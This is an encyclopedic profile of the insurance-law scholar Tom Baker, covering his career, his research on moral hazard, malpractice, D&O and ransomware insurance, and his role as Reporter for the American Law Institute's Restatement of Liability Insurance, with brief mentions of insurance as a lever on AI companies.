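# Tom Baker, insurance-law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania: career and work

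## Who is Tom Baker, and what posts has he held?

Tom Baker is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how insurance affects the people, companies and courts that depend on it. He drafted the Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the common law of that field as rules with comments. People who write about AI risk cite him because some of them hope insurers could push AI companies toward safer conduct, and much of his research is about how far insurers have done anything similar in older industries.

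### Liability insurance, underwriting and moral hazard

Liability insurance pays for the policyholder's legal defence and for damages owed to others, up to a limit, whereas fire and health insurance pay for the policyholder's own losses. If a patient sues a surgeon, for example, the surgeon notifies the insurer, which usually hires the defence lawyer, decides whether to settle, and pays the settlement or judgment up to the policy limit. The surgeon pays the premium, any deductible, and any part of the judgment above the limit.

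Because the insurer usually controls the defence, its interests and the surgeon's can conflict. Suppose the policy limit is $1 million and the patient offers to settle for that amount. At trial, the patient has a 60% chance of winning $3 million and otherwise gets nothing. Settling would cost the insurer $1 million, while a trial would cost it $600,000 on average, excluding legal fees, because the limit caps its share of a loss. The surgeon would pay nothing under the settlement but an average of $1.2 million after a trial. Settling would be much better for the two combined, but an insurer considering only its own costs would refuse.

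Standard liability policies exclude some crimes that are also torts (civil wrongs for which a victim can sue), so the victim may have no insurer to collect from. But professional liability policies sometimes pay for a defence against criminal charges. In *Liability Insurance at the Tort-Crime Boundary*, a paper that Wharton, Penn's business school, lists among his work, Baker argues that economic incentives alone cannot explain these coverage choices. He thinks the pattern fits the idea that liability insurance protects defendants, and fits poorly with the idea that it is a fund for victims.

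Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover an applicant, at what price and on what conditions. If one surgeon in fifty has a claim each year, and the average claim costs $400,000 including the defence, each surgeon costs the insurer an average of $8,000 a year before expenses, profit and a margin for error. Underwriters refine that figure using details about the applicant, such as specialty and past claims. For a new kind of risk, they have few past claims to count, so they rely much more on judgement to set the price.

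Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care, or claim more, because they are insured. For example, a clinic might be able to spend $5,000 a year on a safety check that cuts its yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 3% to 1%. The check prevents an average of $20,000 a year in losses, so an uninsured clinic has good reason to pay for it. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges the same premium either way, the clinic saves $5,000 by skipping the check.

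Insurers can respond by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder, though in this example a tenth would be too little, because the clinic would save only $2,000 a year by running the check. They can also offer a discount of more than $5,000 to clinics that run it, or refuse to cover those that don't. The discount and the refusal work only if the insurer can find out whether the clinic runs the check. If it can, it gains some influence over the clinic's behavior, which scholars call regulation by insurance. In his best-known early article, from 1996, Baker questions whether moral hazard is the neutral, technical idea that reformers of tort law and social welfare have taken it to be.

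### From Harvard to Penn

Baker earned a BA in sociology from Harvard in 1982 and a law degree there in 1986. According to the legal directory Justia, he graduated from law school magna cum laude and worked on the *Harvard Law Review*. Penn's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) reports that he clerked for Judge Juan Torruella of the federal appeals court for the First Circuit and practised at the law firm Covington & Burling. He then served as Associate Counsel to the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra, the prosecutor who investigated the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. He began teaching as an associate professor at the University of Miami.

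In 1997 Baker moved to the University of Connecticut, whose law school is in Hartford, an old centre of the American insurance industry. He spent eleven years there as the first Connecticut Mutual Professor and as Director of the Insurance Law Center. Bill Goddard, who went to law school after selling a radio company, recalls in UConn Law's *Faculty Profile* that he chose Connecticut for its insurance programme and to study with Baker. A law school's profile of its own teacher is likely to be favourable, but Goddard's choice gives some idea of Baker's standing in the field by then.

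The Center has since turned to AI. UConn Law hosted a conference on AI and insurance with the University of Minnesota, where Philip Dawson of Armilla, an AI insurance firm, said that underwriting and cover written specifically for AI were developing faster than expected. Armilla has a commercial interest in that market, but his remark suggests why research on how insurers behave has found new readers.

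Baker joined Penn in 2008 and has a second appointment at Wharton. He also served for a time as the law school's Deputy Dean. Penn Carey Law's *Cross-disciplinary leadership* lists torts, insurance law and policy, risk management and financial services regulation among his courses. He has long been interested in health insurance, and traces that interest to his father, a family doctor in upstate New York. He told Penn Today in *What ails America's health care policies?* (2010) that his father had lived through every stage of American health insurance in the twentieth century. Since 2014 Baker has organised an annual conference for Penn LDI, the university's institute of health economics, on health insurance exchanges, the online marketplaces where people compare and buy health plans.

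Biographies differ on his present title. Penn Almanac's *Penn Law Names Five Faculty to Endowed Professorships* records his appointment, soon after he arrived, as William Maul Measey Professor of Law and Health Sciences. Many biographies still use that title, some without "and Health Sciences". But Penn LDI now lists him as Henry R. Silverman Professor of Law, as does the *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) of Bowhead Specialty, an insurer on whose board he sits.

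Baker probably moved from the Measey chair to the Silverman chair. Anita Allen, a scholar of privacy law and philosophy, was the Silverman Professor before him. PASEF's *2025 Slideshow* (2025), from Penn's association of senior and emeritus faculty, includes her among the newly retired, and Penn LDI now lists her as emeritus. A version of Penn Carey Law's *Meet Our Faculty* that lists Baker as Measey Professor still has Allen in the Silverman chair, so it probably predates the move. Baker is therefore best described as the Henry R. Silverman Professor of Law, a title he held by March 2026. Bowhead's filing dates the title from July 2008, but that is when he came to Penn.

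### The casebook and the COVID tracker

Law students are most likely to meet Baker through his casebook, *Insurance Law and Policy*. The reference entry *Baker, Tom 1959-* dates the first edition, published by the legal publisher Aspen, to 2003. Kyle Logue of the University of Michigan joined him as co-author for later editions, and a fifth came out in 2021. As the original subtitle, *Cases, Materials, and Problems*, suggests, students read court decisions alongside other documents and then work through problems. The book starts with the insurance contract and how courts read it, then covers insurance for the policyholder's own losses and for liability to others. It also discusses what insurance ought to do, so "policy" in the title has two meanings.

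Baker's most widely used public dataset is the COVID Coverage Litigation Tracker, which he set up to follow lawsuits over business interruption insurance. This insurance replaces lost income when damage to property shuts a business down. When governments ordered businesses to close during the pandemic in 2020, many owners claimed on their policies. Insurers mostly refused to pay, and owners sued in large numbers. The policies typically required "direct physical loss of or damage to" property, and insurers argued that neither a virus nor a closure order amounted to that. Many policies also excluded losses from viruses. Penn Carey Law's 2024–25 faculty brochure describes the tracker as a collection of data on state and federal lawsuits by businesses seeking payment for these losses. It does not include owners who accepted a refusal or settled without suing.

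The brochure calls Baker's tracker widely cited. Because it covers both court systems, researchers can use it to compare how policyholders fared in each. *The Hollywood Reporter* also interviewed Baker for an article on Covid-19 insurance claims, according to the American Law Institute's *Tom Baker on Covid-19 and Insurance Claims* (2022).

Any gap between the state and federal courts might partly reflect a difference between judges. Insurance contracts fall under state law, and a federal judge often has to predict what the state's highest court would decide. But the cases were not randomly assigned to the two court systems. A defendant from another state can often move a suit from state to federal court, and the suits that stayed behind may have differed in their policy wording or in the law of the state. A ruling on dismissal also comes early in a lawsuit, so a policyholder who survived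 it could continue the suit but had not yet collected anything.

The tracker also helps with a problem Baker had raised as a scholar. In the chapter *Transparency through Insurance*, he points out that much of what researchers know about civil justice comes from liability insurers' data and staff. He argues that as long as insurers choose what to release, this knowledge will be incomplete and will probably lean toward their policy agenda. He proposes compulsory disclosure. Court records also let researchers count lawsuits and rulings without an insurer's permission, although they reveal little about private settlements.

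### Prizes, consulting and a board seat

In 2024 the Law and Society Association, a group of scholars who study law using social science methods, gave Baker its Harry J. Kalven, Jr. Prize. The prize is for empirical scholarship that has done most to advance research on law and society, which is the kind of work Baker is known for. He has relied heavily on interviews, historical records and data on claims and lawsuits, while many law professors work mainly from court opinions. In 2013 the American Bar Association's section for tort and insurance lawyers gave him its Robert B. McKay award for lifetime scholarly achievement.

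The Katz Center, Penn's institute for Jewish studies, gave Baker a 2025–26 fellowship to study conversion and intermarriage in the United States since the late twentieth century.

Baker has worked in the insurance business for most of the time he has studied it. He consults in insurance disputes, and Bowhead Specialty's *Governance at a Glance* dates his firm, Tom Baker Consulting, to 1994, before he went to Connecticut. He also co-founded Picwell, a company that helped people choose health plans. In May 2024 he joined the board of Bowhead, which sells casualty, professional liability and health care liability insurance. He sits on its audit committee, and the board classes him as independent under New York Stock Exchange rules. He received $160,760 for 2025, about half in cash and half in stock units, according to Bowhead Specialty.

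These ties give him a close view of how insurers and their lawyers behave, which few academics have, but they also mean that he earns money from an industry he writes about. His board seat may end soon because Bowhead is being sold. *Bowhead Specialty to Be Acquired by American Family* (2026), a notice from Bowhead's law firm, Skadden, put the price at $1.2 billion and the target for closing before the end of 2026, subject to approval by regulators and stockholders.

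## What do his books and articles say insurance does to behaviour?

Baker began his research on behaviour by disputing a common-sense idea in economics, that people take less care when someone else will pay. He accepts that this sometimes happens. In his articles and books, he examines when it does, who else contributes to the loss, and what insurers do about it.

### Moral hazard before and after the economists

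In *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard*, Baker (1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers. Many people then thought insurance was immoral, and the word "hazard" still brought to mind the dice game of that name. Insurers used "moral hazard" for applicants of bad character and for policies so generous that they might tempt an honest owner to burn down a building. They claimed to control both problems by turning such applicants away and never letting anyone gain from a loss.

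Baker found no figures from the period showing that these efforts reduced fires. He thinks the talk of moral hazard made insurance look respectable and gave insurers a reason to charge high rates and treat claims with suspicion. Judging an applicant's character often meant applying a stereotype, for example that immigrants and Black people were poor risks.

The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into economics in 1963, in a study of medical care in which he favoured government health insurance. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that insured people who see the doctor more often are responding rationally to a lower price, and that morality has little to do with it. Arrow answered that behaviour can be profitable and still wrong, and gave Judas Iscariot as an example. He thought an economy works well only if people can trust each other not to cheat when they could gain by it. Baker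 clearly prefers Arrow's answer, but he concedes that Pauly's view won.

By the 1990s politicians and columnists were using moral hazard to argue that lower benefits would leave fewer people poor or injured. Baker objects that the economic model assumes, often wrongly, that money makes up for the loss, that the insured person controls whether the loss happens, and that the insurer pays however careless that person was. The owner of a fully insured warehouse may come close to fitting all three assumptions, but a factory worker doesn't, because compensation can't replace a crushed hand and the employer chose the machine.

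Cutting workers' compensation would therefore do little to make workers more careful and would make accidents cheaper for employers. Baker treats a limit on liability as a kind of insurance that injured people provide to whoever injured them. He expects moral hazard to be stronger for employers than for workers, because employers lose only money in an accident and have more control over the workplace.

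The studies he cites mostly fit his argument. When workers' compensation benefits rose, workers filed more claims, but serious accidents did not increase. Evidence from Quebec, which adopted no-fault car insurance in 1978, is more mixed. Marc Gaudry attributed very little of the change in accidents to the no-fault rule, while Rose Anne Devlin concluded that drivers had become less careful. Baker cites both but relies more on Gaudry.

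Baker accepts that insurance has a large effect on what people do after a loss. Patients who pay less out of pocket see doctors and go into hospital more often. But the moral hazard model can't be used to tell whether this extra care is wasteful, because it leaves out benefits to other people, such as less spread of contagious disease. For this reason, he denies that moral hazard is a neutral, technical ground for cutting insurance benefits.

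That much seems right, though Baker goes further than his evidence allows. He writes that nobody has collected the data needed to show that moral hazard calls for a particular policy. Yet he reasons from moral hazard himself when he suggests near-complete liability for those who have the most control over accidents and lose only money in them. McCaffrey (2016), in *The Morals of Moral Hazard*, tries to defend the concept by defining it through contracts and property rights, which he believes removes the hidden value judgements. But he also describes behaviour under moral hazard as a violation of property rights, which Baker would probably not consider neutral.

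In the 1996 article, Baker suggests that if insurers succeed in managing people's incentives, the main result of insurance may be more social control rather than more loss. This idea anticipates most of what he wrote later. *Embracing Risk* (2002), a collection he edited with the legal scholar Jonathan Simon, argues more broadly that institutions had come to treat social problems as risks to manage and were also moving more of those risks back onto individuals. A claim that broad is hard to test, so his studies of particular kinds of insurance are stronger evidence.

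### Malpractice and the patients who never sue

In the early 2000s malpractice premiums jumped, and many doctors blamed lawsuits. In *The Medical Malpractice Myth* (2005) Baker argued that the United States had too much malpractice, and that few victims sued. He drew on studies in which doctors reviewed hospital records. The best known, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered about 30,000 hospital stays in New York in 1984. The reviewers found that negligence had injured the patient in about one stay in a hundred, and fewer than one in fifty of those patients filed a claim.

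Baker attributes the jump in premiums mainly to the underwriting cycle. Insurers compete on price for several years, discover they have set aside too little for claims, and then all raise prices at about the same time. A doctor's premiums can therefore rise sharply even if patients are suing no more than before.

Defenders of tort reform could point out that the Harvard study's reviewers also saw no negligent injury in most of the claims that patients did file. Baker's figures are a good answer to the complaint that patients sue too much, but a weaker one to the complaint that they often sue the wrong doctors.

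The low rate of claims also weakens the case that lawsuits make medicine safer. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013), Baker and Rick Swedloff of Rutgers law school cite an estimate that hospitals bear only 22% of the cost of the injuries that happen in them. A hospital that halves its negligent injuries may see little change in its claims. Baker and Swedloff suspect this is one reason malpractice insurers have put more effort into lobbying for limits on lawsuits than into patient safety.

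### Why D&O insurers left companies alone

D&O insurance covers a company's directors and officers and pays for most shareholder suits. In theory, such suits deter executives from misleading investors, but when an insurer pays, the deterrent effect depends on how much the insurer presses the company to prevent misconduct. Baker and Sean Griffith of Fordham law school interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the trade to find out whether insurers did this. Insurance Journal (2007) reported their early finding that D&O insurers neither required nor supplied measures to prevent losses. Baker and Griffith published their full account in *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), which Baker and Swedloff summarise.

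An insurer could start by charging riskier companies more. Underwriters said they worked hard at this, and no law prevented it. But the differences in price were small compared with the sums insured, and companies got no discount for taking particular precautions. If a company with weak accounting controls paid an extra $200,000 a year for $50 million of cover, that would be unlikely to change how its executives behave.

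Insurers could also monitor companies or make cover depend on better controls, but they did little of either. One senior figure recalled that a customer sent back his detailed recommendations and did not want them in its files. He did not explain why, but a shareholder's lawyer might well have used them against the company.

Once shareholders sue, executives choose their own lawyers and run their own defence. The insurer reimburses the cost and can refuse only unreasonable bills. A settlement needs the insurer's consent, but companies regularly settled without it and then sued the insurer for unreasonably refusing. One claims manager said, "We may insure securities fraud but not real fraud." The policies exclude fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final ruling that fraud took place. A settlement ends the case before any such ruling, so the insurer pays.

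Baker and Griffith think the best explanation is that executives buy the insurance with shareholders' money and don't want an insurer interfering in how they run the business. Another possible explanation from the same research is that some good practices made no measurable difference to outcomes. An insurer that can't tell which precautions prevent lawsuits has little reason to pay for inspections, whatever executives want.

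The policies did leave companies with some risk. Deductibles were substantial, and the limits fell far short of the possible damages in the most serious frauds. The interviews are good evidence that insurers did little monitoring, but they can't show how much misconduct resulted.

### What insurers can do, and where they do it

Baker and Swedloff then compare D&O insurance with four other kinds. They list seven ways liability insurers can influence policyholders: pricing by risk, underwriting, contract terms, control of claims, advice on preventing losses, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. Insurers have an advantage over other advisers because they pay for a covered loss however good their advice was, whereas a consultant's client has to prove negligence to get any money back for bad safety advice.

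The table condenses their comparison.

| Insurance for | Pricing by risk | Insurer's control of claims | Prevention advice | Safety research and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and officers | Individual, with small differences | Shared | Minimal | Minimal |
| Drivers | Based on very large datasets | Complete | Limited | Extensive |
| Gun owners | None, except for gun businesses and clubs | Complete for accidents, none for intentional harm | None, except for gun clubs | None |
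| Doctors and hospitals | By specialty and place for individual doctors, more individual for large organisations | Complete for small practices, shared for large | None to some | Some, but lobbying mostly to limit liability |
| Lawyers | From a flat rate per lawyer to individual pricing | Varies | Limited to extensive | Substantial education, lobbying unknown |

Car insurers give drivers little individual advice, but they have pushed for airbags and seatbelts, which protect everyone on the road. Insurers gain almost nothing by preventing shootings, however, because standard policies exclude intentional harm and so rarely pay the victims. An activist who wants insurers to reduce gun violence would first have to get them to cover the harm it causes.

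Lawyers' insurers seem to do more. The largest mutual insurer of law firms charged the same rate per lawyer for a given policy, but it had refused to renew twenty firms since 1992. Swedloff later found in *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* that firms also ask for help, because a malpractice claim causes them losses that no policy covers. But much of the 2013 comparison comes from older literature, and Baker and Swedloff presented it as groundwork for interviews they had yet to finish.

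Other scholars have made bolder claims for insurers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, Baker's casebook co-author, built on research about guns that Baker had done with Thomas Farrish. In a version of their argument published by the Cato Institute, they write that government regulators have no special advantage in information and earn nothing extra for doing well. Insurers collect detailed data on losses and have to compete with each other. According to a summary on Jotwell, where legal scholars review each other's work, this competition is central to insurers' motive for reducing risk.

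Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz criticised this view in 2022. They accept that insurers limit moral hazard, but call that damage control. Suppose uninsured firms would cause 100 accidents a year. Insurance makes them careless and the number rises to 130, then insurers' inspections bring it down to 110. The inspections prevent 20 accidents, but there are still 10 more than there would be without insurance. In their view, insurance counts as regulation only if the number falls below 100, which they think is uncommon.

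Their test depends on what would happen without insurance, which can be hard to determine, as Baker and Swedloff's account of driving shows. Many drivers own so little that nobody would bother to sue them if they were uninsured. Most of the pressure that liability can put on these drivers comes from compulsory insurance, so there may have been little deterrence for insurance to weaken.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) turns this into a general approach. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, but his approach allows either result. He first looks for reasons firms would take too little care without cover, such as having too few assets to pay for harm they might cause. He then asks whether insurers in that market are able and willing to correct the problem. He notes that sceptics have found insurers that underpriced risks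 to win customers and encouraged box-ticking, while optimists have found insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for research. Baker's own studies include both kinds of insurer, so he is hard to place on either side.

### Setting a price without knowing the odds

Most arguments that insurance can guide behaviour assume that insurers know roughly how likely a loss is. Baker questioned this assumption in *The Shifting Terrain of Risk and Uncertainty on the Liability Insurance Field*, where he described competition for premiums pushing insurers into risks they could calculate only in hindsight. *Uncertainty > Risk* (Baker, 2021) develops the point through the runoff market, in which specialists take over liabilities from policies sold many years earlier.

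Suppose an insurer covered factories in 1970, when it had no idea how many workers would later sue over asbestos. Decades later, it expects to pay another $300 million to $700 million and wants to be rid of the liabilities, so it pays a runoff firm $550 million to take them on. The firm combines them with similar liabilities from other insurers, invests the money until claims fall due, and profits if it settles the claims for less than that payment plus the investment earnings. The market for these deals began with asbestos and hazardous waste, and now includes workers' compensation, pension guarantees and long-term care.

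Baker disputes the argument, made by George Priest of Yale in the 1980s, that courts had destabilised the insurance market by widening liability so far that insurers could no longer predict their losses. Behind that argument is an idea that Jotwell's reviewer calls received wisdom, that insurance works badly or not at all when insurers can't determine the probability of a loss. Baker replies that insurers have always made promises whose cost they did not know, and have many ways to revise, combine and pass on those promises later. He expects them to "muddle through", and wants courts to give much less weight to warnings that wider liability will ruin insurance markets.

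The runoff market shows that an industry can survive very bad guesses. It is weaker evidence about whether a particular business can buy affordable cover, which was a large part of the worry in the 1980s. Baker interviewed people in the runoff trade and acknowledges that not all of them agree with him.

His finding also makes it harder for insurance to regulate behaviour. An insurer that learns the cost of asbestos forty years late could not have charged a factory the right premium at the time. A higher premium might have led the factory to use less asbestos. Even if the insurance market can survive the mistake, workers have already inhaled the dust by the time the insurer discovers it.

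### Ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. Ransomware was so new, and changed so fast, that insurers had few past losses to guide them. Baker and Anja Shortland, a political economist who had worked on kidnapping, interviewed industry insiders to study how insurers responded. In *Insurance and enterprise* (2023), they found that insurers put much of their effort into reducing losses after an attack.

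Insurers had commercial reasons for this. Strict security conditions make cover harder to sell and burden the businesses that buy it, while customers want help after an attack. An insurer can pay for experts to restore the data, and may pay the ransom if that gets the business running sooner.

But a ransom also pays for the next attack. Baker and Shortland discuss Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline that shut down after an attack in 2021. In their account, the ransom bought a key that got the fuel moving sooner. But insurance had failed to provide security, since it had not led the company to prevent the attack and the payment probably encouraged others. Paying can still be the cheapest choice for an individual insurer, because most of the later victims will be other insurers' customers.

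Kidnap insurers have dealt with a similar problem by developing shared protocols for negotiation. Shortland compares the kidnap and cyber insurance markets in *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report for the British security think tank RUSI. The experts at her workshop thought the two crimes were too different for cyber insurers to copy those protocols. They also thought the fast-growing, competitive cyber market had failed to create institutions that put the common good first. Research quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* also concluded that competition was lowering the standards insurers used to assess risk and keeping them from writing security procedures into contracts. Ben-Shahar and Logue, by contrast, had counted competition among the insurers' strengths.

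In their other paper, *The government behind insurance governance* (2023), Baker and Shortland look at what governments contribute to insurance markets. They compare six cases and sort the help into three kinds. Governments regulate the risky activity, as with fire codes for buildings, invest in reducing the risk, for instance by building flood defences, and share the losses, as the United States does for terrorism. If older markets needed this much support, it was probably unreasonable to expect cyber insurers to control ransomware by themselves.

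The insurance industry also asks for such help. *Ransomware* (Pain and Noordhoek, 2022) is a report for the Geneva Association, which represents global insurers. According to Tech Newsday's *Governments Must Do More To Fight Ransomware, Says Insurance Industry* (2022), the report called for more government action against the criminals and opposed a simple ban on ransom payments. It also said that cyber insurance improves a firm's security overall. That may be true, but insurers have an interest in saying so. Firms with good security may also be more likely to buy cover, and insurers may turn away the worst applicants, so insured firms could look safer than uninsured ones even if insurance had not improved their security.

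Work from 2025 has not settled the matter. In a paper published that August, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use cybersecurity to illustrate the limits of liability and insurance as ways to make AI safer. Trout, writing in December, is more hopeful about insurers in general, but he thinks they would do most to reduce harm from AI if a single specialised insurer covered the few major developers for catastrophic risks and the law required those developers to buy the cover. The competitive market that Shortland described is very different from this arrangement. A convincing test would follow similar firms before and after they bought cyber cover and count how many suffered a successful attack.

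## What did he do as Reporter for the Restatement of Liability Insurance, and why was it disputed?

Besides studying what insurers do, Baker worked from 2010 on the rules that courts apply to them, as Reporter for the American Law Institute's first Restatement on insurance. The project took nine years to reach publication, and insurers opposed much of it.

### How a draft becomes a Restatement

American liability insurance law comes mostly from state courts, which often disagree. A Restatement offers these courts a common set of rules, which judges are free to adopt or ignore. The Institute tells Reporters to find the majority rule and the trend in the cases, and to consider which rule fits best with the rest of the law and which works best. This account comes from *Restating or Reshaping the Law?*, a critical history of the project by Schwartz and Appel, two lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon.

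A Reporter can depart from the majority rule. William Barker, a lawyer who advised on the project, quotes guidance that a Reporter should choose the better rule and give reasons. But the Institute's handbook warns that an unelected body has no special authority to make major innovations in public policy. Much of the dispute was about how far Baker could depart from the majority rule under these two instructions.

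The Reporter starts by drafting a few sections. Advisers, whom the Institute appoints for their expertise, and a volunteer group of interested members comment on the draft. After revisions, it goes to the Council, the Institute's governing body, and then to a vote of the whole membership at the annual meeting. Baker and Kyle Logue, his casebook co-author and the project's Associate Reporter, went through nearly 30 drafts, according to the American Law Institute (2018). They kept to topics common to most kinds of liability insurance. In a letter printed in Coverage Opinions' *Update From The Reporters On The ALI Restatement Of Liability Insurance* (2016), they joked that this meant seven years of work instead of twenty.

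### From Principles to Restatement

The project began in 2010 as a "Principles of the Law", in which the Institute recommends what the law should be, often to legislatures and regulators. Members had approved the first two chapters by May 2014. That October the Council turned the project into a Restatement. In a letter to Coverage Opinions' *ALI's Restatement Of The Law Of Liability Insurance* (2015), Baker quoted the Institute's director, Richard Revesz, as explaining that the Restatement label belongs on guidance for courts in fields with established law. Schwartz and Appel suspect that insurers' complaints also played a part. The insurance industry's liaison to the project had resigned in January 2014, alleging bias.

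The new name mattered because judges use Restatements as a guide to existing law. Baker and Logue could defend a rule in the Principles as a good idea, but a rule in the Restatement needed support in court decisions. They revised both chapters, and members had to vote on them again. For example, under the Principles, an insurer had to pay the claim of a policyholder who had carelessly given a wrong answer on the application, and could then collect the extra premium it should have charged. No court decisions supported that remedy, and Baker and Logue dropped it. Under the final rule, the insurer can cancel the policy if the wrong answer was material and the insurer reasonably relied on it.

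Members approved most of the first three chapters in 2016, and the Institute scheduled a final vote for 23 May 2017. Aylward (2018) recounts in *Uncommon Law* that state insurance regulators, trade associations and over a dozen law firms wrote to object in the weeks before the vote. The general counsel of companies such as Johnson & Johnson and Shell Oil also wrote to object. These companies buy liability insurance and might have welcomed rules that favoured policyholders, but their counsel worried about the effect on other kinds of contracts. The Institute postponed the vote the day before the meeting. Members approved the Restatement on 22 May 2018, and the Institute published it in 2019 after rechecking the cases cited in the Reporters' notes.

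The first of the Restatement's four chapters covers how courts read a policy, when a party gives up its rights, and false statements in applications. The second deals with defending and settling lawsuits and the policyholder's duty to cooperate. The third addresses the scope of coverage, conditions such as giving notice of a claim, and policy limits. The fourth covers which terms courts will enforce and what an insurer owes if it breaks its promises.

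### Outside evidence and plain meaning

Courts usually give a clear policy term its plain meaning and refuse to hear outside evidence that would contradict that meaning, such as the term's drafting history. Until early 2018, Baker and Logue proposed making plain meaning only a presumption. A policyholder could overcome it with outside evidence that a reasonable person in its position would read the term differently. The words had to allow that reading, and the evidence had to make it more reasonable than the plain meaning.

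An example in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018) shows the difference. Fuel leaks from a company's delivery truck parked overnight. The company's policy excludes pollutants "being stored" on the truck but covers those in transit. Under the final rule, the court can consider trade custom, so the company wins by showing that fuel businesses routinely leave fuel in parked trucks between deliveries.

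Suppose instead that no such custom existed, but the company found an old letter in which the insurer told a regulator that "stored" meant kept for more than a week. Under the earlier draft, that letter might have changed the meaning of an apparently clear term, but under the final rule, the court would consider it only after finding the term ambiguous.

Baker and Logue described the presumption as a compromise. By their count in 2017, about half of courts followed a strict plain-meaning rule, a third would also look for a hidden ambiguity, and a smaller group considered the whole context. Critics replied that no court had adopted the compromise. Several Council members objected in January 2018, and the Reporters dropped the presumption.

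The final rule on ambiguous terms is in one respect more favorable to insurers than the law of most states. Aylward, who has represented insurers for four decades, explains that most courts find for the policyholder once they decide that a standard term is ambiguous. Under the Restatement, the insurer can still win by showing that a reasonable policyholder would not read the term as the policyholder claims. But he objects that policyholders can use a wider range of evidence than insurers can.

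### When an insurer wrongly refuses to defend

An insurer with a duty to defend must defend any lawsuit that the policy would cover if the allegations were true, even if the suit looks groundless. Suppose a guest slips in a homeowner's house and sues, and the insurer believes the homeowner hid a criminal conviction on the application. Under the Restatement, the insurer has to defend the suit while reserving its right to contest coverage, and can ask a court to release it from the defense. If it refuses to defend, it breaches its duty.

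The Reporters changed their minds twice about what that breach should cost:

| Draft | What the insurer loses |
|---|---|
| Principles, and Restatement draft of 2015 | Control of the defence and settlement, and all its coverage defences (its reasons why the policy does not cover the claim) |
| Drafts of 2016 and 2017 | Control, and its coverage defences if it had no reasonable basis for refusing |
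| Final text | Control only |

Under the first version, the insurer would have had to pay the guest's damages, up to the policy limit, even if the homeowner had lied. Under the final text, it can still argue that the policy was void. But Barker, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Developments in Excess Judgment Liability* that a court may take away an insurer's coverage defences if it refused in bad faith.

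Baker and Logue wanted to stop insurers from turning a promise to defend into a promise to reimburse legal bills later. Suppose a defence costs $80,000, and half of the policyholders whom an insurer wrongly refuses to defend never sue for the money. If the insurer only has to pay the bill late when it loses such a suit, refusing costs it $40,000 on average. A homeowner who can't afford a lawyer may also lose a case that a good defence would have won. Jeffrey Stempel (2015), a legal scholar, supported the Institute's original approach as better suited to the purpose of insurance.

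But forfeiture can be far out of proportion to the harm. An insurer that wrongly declined to fund an $80,000 defence might have to pay a $1 million judgment that its policy plainly excluded. Sarah Vance, a federal judge in Louisiana, asked the Reporters how often insurers wrongly refused to defend and whether the problem was growing, and she found no empirical evidence in their notes. In *With Insurance Liability Restatement, American Law Institute Deviates from Its Mission*, Marrkand (2017) counted nearly thirty states where insurers keep their coverage defences unless they acted in bad faith. Marrkand co-chairs the insurance group at the law firm Mintz Levin, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, published her paper four days before the planned vote.

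### When an insurer should settle

A policy limit can lead an insurer to prefer a trial to a settlement. Suppose a driver's limit is $100,000, the claimant offers to settle for that amount, and there is a 40% chance of a $500,000 verdict. Leaving defence costs aside, an insurer that counts only its own exposure expects to lose $40,000 at trial, so it refuses the offer. An insurer that counts the whole judgment expects a loss of $200,000, so it accepts.

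Courts dealt with this conflict long before the Restatement. Some courts describe an insurer that refuses such an offer as "gambling with the insured's money", according to The ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions*, which reproduces the 2017 draft. The Restatement requires the insurer to decide as a reasonable insurer would if it had to pay the entire judgment. If the insurer unreasonably refuses the offer and the claimant wins, it owes the full $500,000. Its expected loss at trial then becomes $200,000, so refusing no longer saves it money.

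The insurer doesn't have to accept every offer within the limit. If the claimant had only a 15% chance of winning, the expected judgment would be $75,000, and a reasonable insurer could refuse to pay $100,000. The driver would still owe $400,000 if the claimant won.

Settlement offers are hardest to judge when reasonable people disagree about the odds at trial. Under the 2016 draft, an insurer was liable for refusing an offer even at the high end of the reasonable range. Robert Cusamano, a former general counsel of the insurer ACE, objected that reasonable estimates for the same case can differ by several hundred percent. If careful lawyers put the chance of a $500,000 verdict anywhere between 10% and 30%, a reasonable settlement could be anywhere between $50,000 and $150,000, and claimants would learn to ask for the top figure. Before the 2017 meeting, Baker and Logue softened the rule so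 that an insurer is liable only if it refuses an offer that a reasonable insurer would have accepted.

Marrkand also objected that an insurer might have to make a settlement offer when the claimant had not made one, a duty the Texas Supreme Court had declined to impose. The Reporters kept a mild version of this duty, under which making no offer can be unreasonable if the claim is clearly worth much more than the policy limit, but the insurer may have good tactical reasons to wait.

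Critics also objected, without success, to a comment under which an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle must pay any punitive damages the jury then awards, even if the policy would not have covered them. The highest courts of California and Colorado had decided otherwise, and the critics have a good point that the rule lets the wrongdoer escape the punishment. The Reporters answered that the policyholder would never have faced the award if the insurer had settled. Victor Schwartz moved to strike the comment at the 2018 meeting, but members voted the motion down.

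### Priest's economic case and the reply

Priest (2015), in *A Principled Approach to Insurance Law*, made the fullest economic argument against the project. He thinks insurance law should above all make insurance as widely available as possible, because people with little money can't save enough to cover a large liability. Insurers keep premiums down by grouping similar risks and by excluding losses that policyholders can prevent more cheaply themselves. They also leave some risks to separate policies, so that a factory that might pollute buys pollution cover and a bakery with an ordinary policy doesn't have to pay for it.

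If an insurer loses its pollution exclusion because it wrongly refused to defend the factory, the group that includes the bakery bears the cost. Premiums rise, and the customers with the lowest risks or the least money are likely to drop out first. Priest concludes that rules that help a policyholder after a loss can harm policyholders in general.

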